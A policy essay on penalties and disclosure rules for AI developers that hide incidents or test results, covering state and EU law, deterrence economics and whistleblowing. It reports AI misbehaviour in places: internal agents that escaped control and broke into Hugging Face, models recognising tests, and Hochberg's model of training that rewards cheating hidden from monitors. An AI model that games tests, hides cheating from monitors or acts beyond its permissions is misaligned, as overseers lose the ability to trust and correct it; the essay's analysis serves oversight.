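Test results can reveal a dangerous ability before it causes an incident. California requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, when they release a new model. Signatories of the EU code send a more detailed report to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. The code also asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these to check the developer's description against what the model did,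 although five samples will rarely contain an uncommon failure.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment it conducts under its own safety framework. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain why, keep the redacted information for five years and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. This division is sensible because only the regulator might need instructions for defeating a safeguard.

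These duties mostly arise when a company releases a model. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an internal model may not have to publish anything for months. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report some test results whether or not they plan a release. If testing showed that a covered model could materially help people develop biological weapons, enough to seriously threaten public safety, the developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department.

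### How selective results mislead

A developer can mislead people by selectively publishing genuine results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score reflects luck as well as quality.

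Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points above the true value on average. The effect can be larger in a safety test with a pass mark. A model that passes 20% of the time has a 99.8% chance of passing at least once in 27 runs, and the developer could then truthfully report that it passed.

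Meta also submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which ranked second on the site. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. No law required Meta to disclose its private tests, and the rankings measured popularity rather than safety, so this wasn't concealment in the sense used here. But a developer could do the same with safety results by testing one version and releasing another.

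Selective release of results can badly distort the evidence in a whole field, as it did in research on antidepressants. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared published trials of 12 drugs with the complete set that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 94% of the published trials appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. This comparison was possible only because the FDA had received every result.

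An AI regulator can require a developer to register, before testing starts, which safety tests it will use to decide on a release, how many times it will run each one and what counts as a pass. Afterwards the developer would report every result, the number of variants it tried and the exact version behind each score. If it picked the best of several variants, it should test that variant again and report the new score, which removes the advantage of having picked a lucky result.

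Developers could fairly object to disclosing every test. They run thousands of small tests while training a model, most of them uninformative, and a full list would reveal their methods to rivals. The duty can be limited to tests that inform a decision about release or internal use, with the details going only to the regulator. Developers would still choose which tests count, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, where an assessment outside the safety framework doesn't have to appear in the public report. The regulator should therefore be able to see the complete internal list of tests and ask why a bad result isn't in the report.

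### Five forms of concealment

A developer can violate a legal duty to disclose in several ways, some more serious or harder to prove than others.

| Form | Example | What the regulator has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | The developer reports a break-in three weeks after finding it | When the company knew enough to start the clock, and when the report arrived |
| Omission | It never reports the break-in, or leaves out the theft of customers' data | The duty covered the event or fact, and the company knew about it |
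| False statement | It reports that its agents reached no outside system | The statement was wrong, and the company knew this |
| Deliberate ignorance | Managers suspect more break-ins and tell staff not to search the logs | Managers believed there probably were more, and acted to avoid finding out |
| Destroyed records | Staff delete logs after the regulator asks for them | The records existed, and someone deleted them to obstruct the regulator |

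A late report is usually the least serious violation, since the regulator still gets the information. The law can punish lateness without proof of intent, but it has to specify exactly when the reporting period starts. In California it starts at discovery, which lets a company argue that it hadn't finished investigating. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when the company has facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, even if nobody there drew the right conclusion. A regulator could therefore argue under the Act that OpenAI's period for reporting the loss of control started with the warning signs it missed, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

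A company accused of failing to report an event can best defend itself by saying that it considered the event and decided the duty didn't apply. Under the current state definition, that defence will often succeed. A law can weaken it by making developers keep a short written record of each event that staff flagged and the reason for any decision not to report it. OpenAI's new process could produce such records routinely. From them, a regulator could learn who knew about an event and when, which is the main uncertainty in the wiki case.

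The regulator also has to prove that the company knew, which is difficult because one engineer may have seen the alert and another the damage. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. That case involved a similar duty, since the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Not every court accepts this reasoning, so an AI law should state whose knowledge counts as the company's. The law could count the knowledge of anyone responsible for safety, security or monitoring.

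A false statement is worse than an omission because it can persuade a regulator to stop looking. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression", with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The quoted phrase could cover a company that publishes one passing result and leaves out 26 failures. But the ban would apply only to the public report on a new model. Prosecutors would need to use the general federal law against false statements for a lie in an incident report, and that law requires proof that the lie was wilful. The sponsors could extend the ban to incident reports by adding a few words.

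Destroying records should be treated most severely because it can hide every other violation. Federal law already makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started, but intent is hard to prove when software deletes logs automatically every month. With a fixed retention period, the regulator would only have to show that the logs were gone before the period ended. Until such rules exist, authorities have to request that records be kept. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded the preservation of evidence about the Hugging Face hack.

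Deliberate ignorance is the hardest form to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness isn't enough. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI didn't use those guardrails in its internal test, but that doesn't show that it wanted to avoid finding out. The case would be much stronger if a manager had read the early warnings and told staff not to investigate.

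A company can also have an honest reason for not knowing. OpenAI, for example, says it needs months to search its agent logs. The law can avoid most arguments about motive by requiring developers to look. It could require them to monitor every internal agent that can run code or reach a network, and to search for similar cases within 30 days of a serious incident. A developer that finds an agent posting on one outside website would have to check whether other agents are doing the same elsewhere. The regulator would then have to prove only that the developer didn't search, not what its managers suspected.

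## Calculating how large the penalty must be

A developer benefits from hiding an incident if the gain from silence exceeds the expected penalty. The penalties in American state law are far too small to affect the largest developers' decisions.

### The basic rule

Economists usually approach this the way Becker (1968) did in *Crime and Punishment*: people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. Call the company's gain from hiding an incident *G*, the penalty *F* and the detection probability *p*, and assume for now that the company always pays if the regulator finds out. A company that hides the incident keeps *G* and pays *F* with probability *p*, so on average it ends up *G* − *pF* better off than if it had reported. Hiding doesn't pay if

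*p* × *F* ≥ *G*, which is the same as *F* ≥ *G*/*p*.

If the regulator would find one hidden incident in five, the penalty has to be at least five times the gain. In practice, some discovered cases never lead to a penalty. For example, a regulator might notice 40% of hidden incidents, prove concealment in 70% of those and win on appeal in 70% of the proven cases. The company would then pay for only about 20% of hidden incidents, so the calculation should use 20% for *p* rather than 40%.

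*G* covers only what the company gains by hiding the incident instead of reporting it, such as avoiding a product delay. *F* can include more than the fine, because customers may leave a company that lied to them. If the company also loses *G* when it is caught, the minimum penalty falls to (1 − *p*)*G*/*p*, which is four times *G* when *p* is 0.2.

The rule assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome. Becker showed that if offenders enjoy risk, raising *p* deters them more than raising *F* by the same percentage, and that the reverse holds if they dislike it. He cites studies of seven serious crimes across American states, which usually found that *p* had the larger effect. Those studies covered offences like burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence about companies, but delay gives managers a similar reason to give *p* more weight. A fine may come years after the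 decision, when the managers responsible have left. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a fine paid in five years deters only 62% as much as one paid today, so a $500 million penalty would have to rise to about $805 million to have the same effect.

Employing few inspectors and charging enormous fines would be a bad plan for AI, partly because regulators make mistakes. The argument for it is that inspectors and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from the company to the state.

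### Punishing honest companies by mistake

Suppose a company that reports everything still has a probability *q* of paying the penalty, because a regulator or court gets its case wrong. Honesty then costs it *qF* on average, and the rule becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *G*.

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because a company can be fined even if it is honest. If hiding an incident gains a company $100 million and the probability of being punished for it (*p*) is 0.2, the penalty must be at least $500 million when the regulator never punishes an honest company. If the probability of punishing an honest company (*q*) is 0.05, the penalty must be at least $667 million. If *q* were as high as *p*, no fine would be large enough.

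In this formula, raising the chance of wrongful punishment by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as lowering the chance of detection by one point. *Judicial Errors* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested that prediction in a laboratory, where participants could steal money from each other and sometimes received the wrong verdict. Wrongful punishment weakened deterrence more than missed thefts did, largely because the participants disliked risk. The managers who decide whether to report may be just as cautious, even though a large company can absorb a fine more easily than a person can.

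Mistakes also limit how high the fine can go. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a draft essay with simple algebra, considers developers that can choose whether to join an international regime. If membership is worth *V* to an honest developer and following the rules costs *C*, the developer joins only if *F* is below (*V* − *C*)/*q*. With the essay's invented numbers, the fine has to be between about €1.0 billion and €4.7 billion. The upper limit matters most for a country the developer could do without, and much less for the developer's home country or largest market.

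Wrongful punishment is most likely to come from a vague duty, such as one that depends on the states' definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators who want to raise the fine should clarify that definition first.

### What current laws and bills would charge

California, Illinois and New York each set a maximum penalty per violation (California Legislature, *SB 53*; Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*; New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026, for the RAISE Act). The EU's maximum rises with the size of the company (European Commission, *Article 101*). Two bills in Congress would impose penalties by the day. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and the other is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced.

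The table applies each of them to a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue that hides one incident for 75 days, about as long as OpenAI seems to have kept quiet about the German wiki.

| Law or bill | Penalty | How it counts | Most the developer could pay for the hidden incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Per violation | $1 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | From January 2027 |
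| Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Begins to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not specified | $1.5 billion | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Per day | $120 million, for the 60 days after the reporting deadline | Not passed |
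| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million, with no stated maximum | Per day | Nothing, because it has no duty to report incidents | Not passed |

Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentioned only the $20 million figure, but hiding an incident would fall under the bill's lower rate. The $20 million rate applies after the government orders a company to shut down or limit a model. Such an order also requires the company to preserve the model's weights and usage data, so deleting logs at that point could cost $20 million a day. The bill leaves out incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face breach.

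The state laws don't specify whether each day a company fails to report an incident is a separate violation. A company can still commit several violations over a single incident, for instance by failing to report it, making a misleading statement about it and ignoring its own safety framework. Those three violations would cost the company up to $3 million in California. They would cost up to $7 million each in New York and Illinois if the courts there treated the later violations as repeats, for a total of up to $17 million across the three states. New York would have to prove 168 violations to collect $500 million under its law alone.

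All three states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but their fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has a separate charge of $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement. A company whose statement stayed false for a year would owe $365,000.

These amounts are low because legislators cut them during negotiations. A California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's maximums had been $10 million and $30 million. New York Law Journal (2025) called the new amounts "modest" and reported that the governor had pushed them down. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI safety rules coming to Illinois* quotes the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, as saying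 at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have tied penalties to the cost of computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $2 billion on computing to train a model could have been fined up to $200 million for a first violation and up to $600 million for a later one.

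The EU's ceiling is much higher, and it covers misleading answers and refused access as well as unreported incidents. The Commission has to prove only negligence. But the 3% limit applies to the previous year's turnover, which is a weakness in an industry that grows this fast. If the developer in the table had taken in $20 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $600 million. Article 101 also does not make clear whether several violations in one case share a ceiling.

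### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and that reporting an incident would delay a new product that accounts for a tenth of it. A delay of one week would cost about $96 million in sales, one month about $411 million and three months about $1.2 billion. The lost profit would be smaller, since some customers would buy later, but the damage could be greater if a rival released its product first. The developer could therefore plausibly gain $100 million, or several times that, by hiding the incident.

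| Gain from hiding | Penalty needed if *p* = 0.05 | If *p* = 0.2 | If *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = 0.8 | Lowest *p* at which a $1.5 billion fine is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $200 million | $50 million | $20 million | $12.5 million | 0.7% |
| $100 million | $2 billion | $500 million | $200 million | $125 million | 6.7% |
| $300 million | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $375 million | 20% |
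| $1 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | $1.25 billion | 67% |

A $3 million fine is too small in every row, even if discovery is certain. The developer takes in that much in about half an hour. For a gain of $100 million, a state would have to raise its maximum more than fortyfold even if the chance of detection were 80%.

The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion offsets gains from concealment of up to $300 million at *p* = 0.2. That is probably enough for an incident that would delay a product by a week or two. For one that would delay it by three months, the maximum is enough only if the Commission would discover about 82% of hidden incidents and impose the full 3%, and Article 101 requires the fine to be proportionate.

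Daily charges are a stronger deterrent the longer a company stays silent. Under the Kill Switch Act, hiding an incident for 75 days costs up to $120 million, so at *p* = 0.8 the expected penalty is at most $96 million, just short of a $100 million gain. At *p* = 0.2, the company would have to stay silent for 250 days past the deadline before the expected penalty matched the gain. Because the charge keeps growing, a company that has missed the deadline still has a reason to report the incident, but the charge does little to deter a company that only needs to keep the incident secret until a product launch the following week.

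The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or 0.7% of this developer's revenue. A company could reasonably pay that to avoid handing over its model weights, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged that the minimum would hurt even the largest companies. The bill's ban on releasing a model without complying would hurt much more than the minimum penalty.

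### Estimating how much stays hidden

Nobody can count the incidents that companies have successfully hidden, so *p* has to be estimated from indirect evidence. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, gives the best-known estimate for companies, using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists were unusually suspicious of them. More old frauds then came to light at these companies than at companies with other auditors.

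If fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and in the ordinary group, the difference in exposed fraud comes from how hard people looked. Let *d* be the normal chance of discovery and *D* the chance under the extra scrutiny. The rate of exposed fraud in the ordinary group divided by the rate among Andersen's former clients is *d*/*D*. Since *D* can't be more than 1, *d* can't be more than this ratio. Dyck, Morse and Zingales put the ratio at about one third, and estimated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

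If *p* is one third, the penalty must be at least three times the gain. Hidden AI incidents are probably harder to find than accounting fraud, because no outside auditor or short seller routinely examines what a company's internal agents do. An agent that breaks into another company is an exception, since the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did. A regulator without access should therefore assume a *p* well below one third for incidents that stay inside the company.

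A regulator with access can measure *p* more directly. It could have a few trusted employees plant records of invented incidents in the logs without telling the inspectors. If inspectors found 10 of 50, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. For a gain of $100 million, the penalty would then have to be between about $300 million and $1 billion. The test could also overestimate *p*, because planted records may be easier to find than incidents that somebody is hiding.

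A different method compares two groups that search independently. Suppose inspectors find 20 hidden incidents in a year, outside researchers find 15, and six appear on both lists. The inspectors found six of the researchers' 15, or 40%, which suggests that their 20 were also about 40% of all hidden incidents, for a total of about 50. Both groups probably tend to find the same easy cases, which would make this estimate too low.

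### Raising the chance of discovery

Longer log retention can sharply reduce the penalty a regulator needs. Suppose inspectors visit on four random dates a year, and each visit has a 50% chance of detecting a hidden incident if its logs still exist. If the developer keeps logs for 30 days, inspectors find about 15% of hidden incidents, and the penalty must be about $650 million to deter concealment that would gain the developer $100 million. With 90 days of logs, inspectors find about 41%, and the required penalty falls to about $245 million.

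Employees can also raise *p* because they often know about a problem before any inspector could. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator, revealed only 7%. If an employee would report a hidden incident 25% of the time, and inspectors would independently find it 20% of the time, the combined chance of detection is 40%. The penalty required for a $100 million gain then falls from $500 million to $250 million.

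In the same study, 82% of the whistleblowing employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. SB 53 forbids retaliation and makes it easier to prove. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the company's action, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

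The main weakness is that SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices an agent posting on somebody's website may not qualify. Illinois uses the same narrow definition, though its general whistleblower law still covers everyone else. SB 53 also protects reports to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on them, but not to journalists, whom OpenAI's employees spoke to about the wiki. A better law would protect anyone who works for a developer, including contractors.

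Neither California nor Illinois offers whistleblowers a reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees revealed 41% of frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, and 14% in other industries, though health care may also differ in other ways.

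Whistleblower rewards based on a percentage of the fine don't work well when the fine is small. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which is little compensation for an AI researcher who could lose a job that pays more than that each year. Under the SEC's rule, a fine of exactly $1 million wouldn't qualify for a reward. Thirty percent of a $1.5 billion fine would be $450 million, far more than anyone needs to come forward. An AI law could guarantee a minimum reward of several years' pay and cap rewards at perhaps $20 million.

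Companies worry that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal reporting, or to wait while a violation grows. The SEC partly solves this by letting employees report internally first. If they then contact the agency within 120 days, it treats them as having reported to it on the date of their internal report. An AI regulator could copy that rule, with a shorter period for ongoing incidents.

### Why the fine can't rise indefinitely

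American courts may reject a very large fine for failing to disclose something. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The Supreme Court ruled that it would be grossly disproportionate for the government to keep all of it, because the money was legal and the government had lost only information. The Court hasn't settled whether the constitutional ban on excessive fines protects companies. If it does, a regulator defending a large fine would do better to stress the danger the company hid than the low chance of catching the company, since courts applying *Bajakajian* compare the fine with the gravity of the offence.

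A company could also object to how an agency imposes the fine. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security set penalties after a hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to seek fines for securities fraud, and developers would probably argue that they are entitled to a jury too. The state laws avoid this problem because the attorney general has to sue in court.

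In the EU, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation when it sets a fine. The fine must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the need to dissuade gives the Commission a reason to consider how likely a violation is to be detected. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a weak appeal is risky.

A young laboratory may have raised billions of dollars but have almost no sales, so the EU's maximum fine would be €15 million. At *p* = 0.2, that deters only gains below €3 million. A law could instead set the ceiling at a share of revenue or a share of spending on computing, whichever is higher. The computing measure would revive the useful part of SB 1047. Even with a higher ceiling, some companies couldn't pay a fine large enough to deter them, and no fine adds much deterrence once a company is close to bankruptcy.

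Setting every penalty at the maximum would also weaken marginal deterrence, which gives offenders a reason not to commit a worse offence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) include the concept in their survey of the field, *Law, Public Enforcement of*. Suppose a company has failed to report an incident and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out. If destroying the logs lowers that chance to 10%, the penalty for destroying them must be at least five times the penalty for not reporting. If both offences carry the same maximum penalty, a company that has missed its reporting deadline has a strong reason to delete the logs.

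### Penalties for managers and loss of market access

Shareholders pay a company's fine, but managers decide whether to hide an incident. If a company worth $500 billion is fined $500 million, it loses 0.1% of its value, so an executive who owns $50 million of its shares loses about $50,000. The executive might lose far more if an honest report ruined a product launch.

The three state laws fine only the company. Personal liability would change an executive's calculation even if the company was too rich or too poor for fines to matter. American chief executives already have to certify their companies' financial reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's questions, who can be prosecuted if the company doesn't answer.

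An AI law could require a senior executive to sign a statement every quarter that the company has reported every incident it had to. Executives might then prefer not to know about incidents, so they should also have to certify that staff searched the logs. If the law also bars the regulator from using employees' interview answers against them, prosecutors would have to rely mostly on documents and messages. Liability should stay with senior people, or companies will blame whichever engineer saw the alert.

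Losing access to a market can cost more than any fine. Suspending a product that brings in a tenth of the example developer's revenue for 30 days would cost about $411 million in sales. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, a 30-day suspension there would cost about $820 million. The government can also impose this sanction quickly, as it did when export controls took Fable 5 off the market.

Withdrawing a model also harms the customers who use it. A hospital or bank that relies on the model may have no good replacement, so regulators will hesitate to withdraw it, and companies know this. A threat that regulators are unlikely to carry out adds little to the expected penalty. A threat to block the next release is more believable, because nobody depends on that product yet. Blocking a release also suits cases where a company refuses access, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would use it for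 these. For internal agents, the closest equivalent is an order to stop running them until the company has accounted for the incident.

### Making developers bet on their own models

All of these sanctions require the regulator to discover what the company knows. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) proposes a way to make the company act on what it knows instead. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much business it may do based on its model's results in the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the licences so that a developer can expect to earn back the fee if its model complies with the rules but not if it breaks them. A developer that knows its model is unsafe should then stay out, without anyone having to prove what it knew.

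In the simplest version, the value of the licence starts at the fee and changes after each test by a factor of

1 + *λ*(*h* − *τ*).

Here *h* is the test score, *τ* is the required average and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the developer chooses. Suppose a model must pass more than 90% of its tests, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and the developer sets *λ* at 0.5. Each pass multiplies the licence's value by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the model passes 190 of 200 tests, the licence ends up worth about 27 times its fee, up to any maximum the regulator sets, but if it passes only 180, the licence ends up worth about 4% of the fee.

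Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work only if the rule meets two conditions. First, any mixture of two sets of test results that break the rule must also break it. Otherwise a developer could build two noncompliant models, switch between them at random and produce results that look compliant. Second, the set of forbidden results must include its boundary, so a model that only just reaches the threshold fails.

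In one experiment, models had to tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training photos, 95% of the waterbirds appeared in front of water, so a model could do well by looking at the background instead of the bird. The regulator wanted to exclude models that did this. With a fee of 15 units and a maximum licence of 250, the model trained to avoid the shortcut reached the maximum, and the other model never earned back its fee.

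A frontier developer would be much harder to regulate this way. The scheme relies on tests that reflect how the model behaves in use, and frontier models often recognise tests. A government would also need a practical way to limit a company's market share according to a score. Even then, the scheme would address bad test results and not hidden incidents, because an agent's break-in last month doesn't necessarily affect how the model scores today. It could still reduce a developer's incentive to hide a dangerous ability before release. A regulator could try it first on a narrow requirement with a clear pass rate, such as refusing requests for help with malware.

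## Keeping penalties from discouraging tests and reports

A large penalty for concealment gives a developer a reason to report its incidents, but also a reason to hide them more carefully or avoid finding them. Both side effects get stronger as the penalty rises, so a legislature that only raises the fine could end up knowing less about AI systems.

### Paying to stay hidden

The basic formula for the penalty treats the detection probability as fixed. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) considers offenders who can spend money to lower it, and concludes that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best. With a penalty of *F*, hiding that lowers the detection probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ saves a developer (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *F* on average. If a developer can cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, hiding is worth up to $150 million when the penalty is $500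 million, and up to $300 million when it is $1 billion.

Suppose the regulator finds half of all hidden incidents, but a developer could cut that to one in five by spending $200 million to move a project to a separate site with its own staff. At a penalty of $500 million, the move isn't worth the money, because it would raise the developer's expected total cost from $250 million to $300 million. At $1 billion, the move lowers that total from $500 million to $400 million, so the developer makes it. Doubling the penalty therefore increases deterrence by 60% instead of 100%, and the regulator finds one in five hidden incidents instead of half.

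A regulator can limit this effect by making concealment harder. Fixed retention periods for logs help. Protections for whistleblowers also help, because a company can restructure a project more easily than it can ensure that everyone who worked on it stays silent.

Inspections can also make silence more valuable. When a regulator examines a company and finds nothing, the public trusts the company more. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) calls this the confidence effect, and a company that has hidden a bad result benefits from it too. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that sellers of an asset disclose less often as the damages for silence, or the chance of being caught, go up. Both results come from models in which the company is trying to impress buyers. They matter less for a confidential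 report to a regulator, although a developer that passes an inspection will tell its customers.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, describes a similar effect in the training of AI systems. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and if a developer withholds the reward each time a monitor catches the system cheating on a task, cheating that the monitor misses still earns it. Training then favours concealed cheating over open cheating if concealment lowers the chance of detection by more than the burden it adds, measured as a share of the reward. In Hochberg's mathematical model, this is a problem on tasks that the AI system isn't confident it can solve, while on easier tasks the penalty can restore honest work. Developers could instead remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing a flawed test, or reward the system for reporting that a task is impossible.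 Nobody has yet tested the mathematical model's conditions on the training of large language models. In 266 published training runs that Hochberg reanalysed, one warning sign, solutions that passed a visible test but failed hidden ones, was less common when penalties were higher.

### When it pays not to test

A developer that doesn't run a test has no result to conceal. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded, paradoxically, that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if the law makes disclosure mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers who know that testing is easy will suspect a silent seller of hiding something, so the seller tests and publishes the result. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers assume that a law-abiding seller without a published result hasn't tested, so the seller can skip testing without arousing suspicion.

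For a numerical example, suppose a test for a dangerous ability costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of a bad result. A good result would bring the developer $20 million in extra business. Disclosing a bad one would delay the product, at a cost of $300 million. If the developer hides a bad result, the regulator discovers this with probability 0.2, and the developer then pays the penalty *F* but avoids the delay. In millions of dollars, the test is worth

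0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 − 2 = −14

to a developer that discloses every result, and

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.2 × *F* − 2 = 16 − 0.02*F*

to one that hides bad results. Not testing is worth zero.

| Penalty for hiding a bad result | Value of testing and hiding a bad result | Value of testing and disclosing everything | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16 million | −$14 million | Tests, and hides a bad result |
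| $500 million | $6 million | −$14 million | Tests, and hides a bad result |
| $1 billion | −$4 million | −$14 million | Doesn't test |
| $2 billion | −$24 million | −$14 million | Doesn't test |

Once the penalty passes $800 million, the developer stops testing. No penalty is large enough to make it test and disclose, because it can always avoid the penalty by not testing.

Dahm and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more general model. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information. In one of their examples, the best policy leaves some results concealed, even if extra inspections cost nothing. A developer that hides a bad result at least knows about the danger and may fix it quietly, which it couldn't do if it had never tested.

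Economists disagree about how much this lost testing matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, and that sellers should have to disclose. Some information only helps one side get a better price, so society loses little if nobody collects it. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result assumes buyers and sellers start out equally well informed. Mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome when sellers start out knowing more, as AI developers nearly always do.

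Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to collect more of it, so consumers hear good news more often. The two rules have the same effect if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, because consumers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risks. But an AI developer may be unable to pay for all the harm, because an accident could cost more than the company is worth. These models also count only harm to customers. A dangerous AI system can harm people who never bought it, so the models understate the harm that can result from not running a safety test.

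### Monitoring that produces evidence against the company

Companies also find problems by auditing themselves, and regulators can't easily do this for them. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to check 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas plants. But whatever a company finds can become evidence against it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how the brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found without the audit.

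*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analysed this problem for employees' crimes. Internal policing prevents some crimes but makes the rest easier to prove. A company fined for its employees' crimes may therefore prefer not to watch them closely, and a higher fine can lead to less policing.

Suppose a developer that barely monitors its agents has ten incidents a year, and the regulator finds 10% of them. Good monitoring would reduce the number of incidents to six, but its alerts would create records that raise the regulator's chance of finding each one to 30%. If the developer is fined $100 million for each discovered incident, its expected fines are $100 million a year without monitoring and $180 million with it. Monitoring would prevent four incidents but add $80 million to the developer's expected fines, and doubling the fine would double that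 increase.

Arlen proposes setting the fine according to how well the company polices itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose reducing the fine to the extent that the regulator relied on the company's own audit to find the violation. An AI regulator that compares internal alerts with incident reports would rely on the company's monitoring constantly, so without such a rule it would give developers a reason to make their monitors less sensitive.

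Credit for self-policing is also easy to abuse. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that several areas of American law already reduce liability for companies with compliance programmes. A company can earn such a reduction with an impressive manual and a monitor that rarely flags anything. The regulator should base the reduction on what the monitor catches, and can measure this by planting invented incidents.

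### How large the self-reporting discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much less a company should pay if it comes forward. A company that stays silent has an expected penalty of *pF*, so it will report if reporting costs no more than that. With a detection probability of 0.2 and a penalty of $500 million, the limit is $100 million. The discount therefore has to be at least

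*F* − *pF* = (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which is $400 million, or 80%.

That doesn't make the underlying misconduct more attractive, even though it looks generous. A company deciding whether to take an illegal risk faces an expected penalty of $100 million whether it would later report or stay silent. The regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and a company that dislikes risk gets a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. With AI incidents, an early report may also help the regulator stop an agent that is still running.

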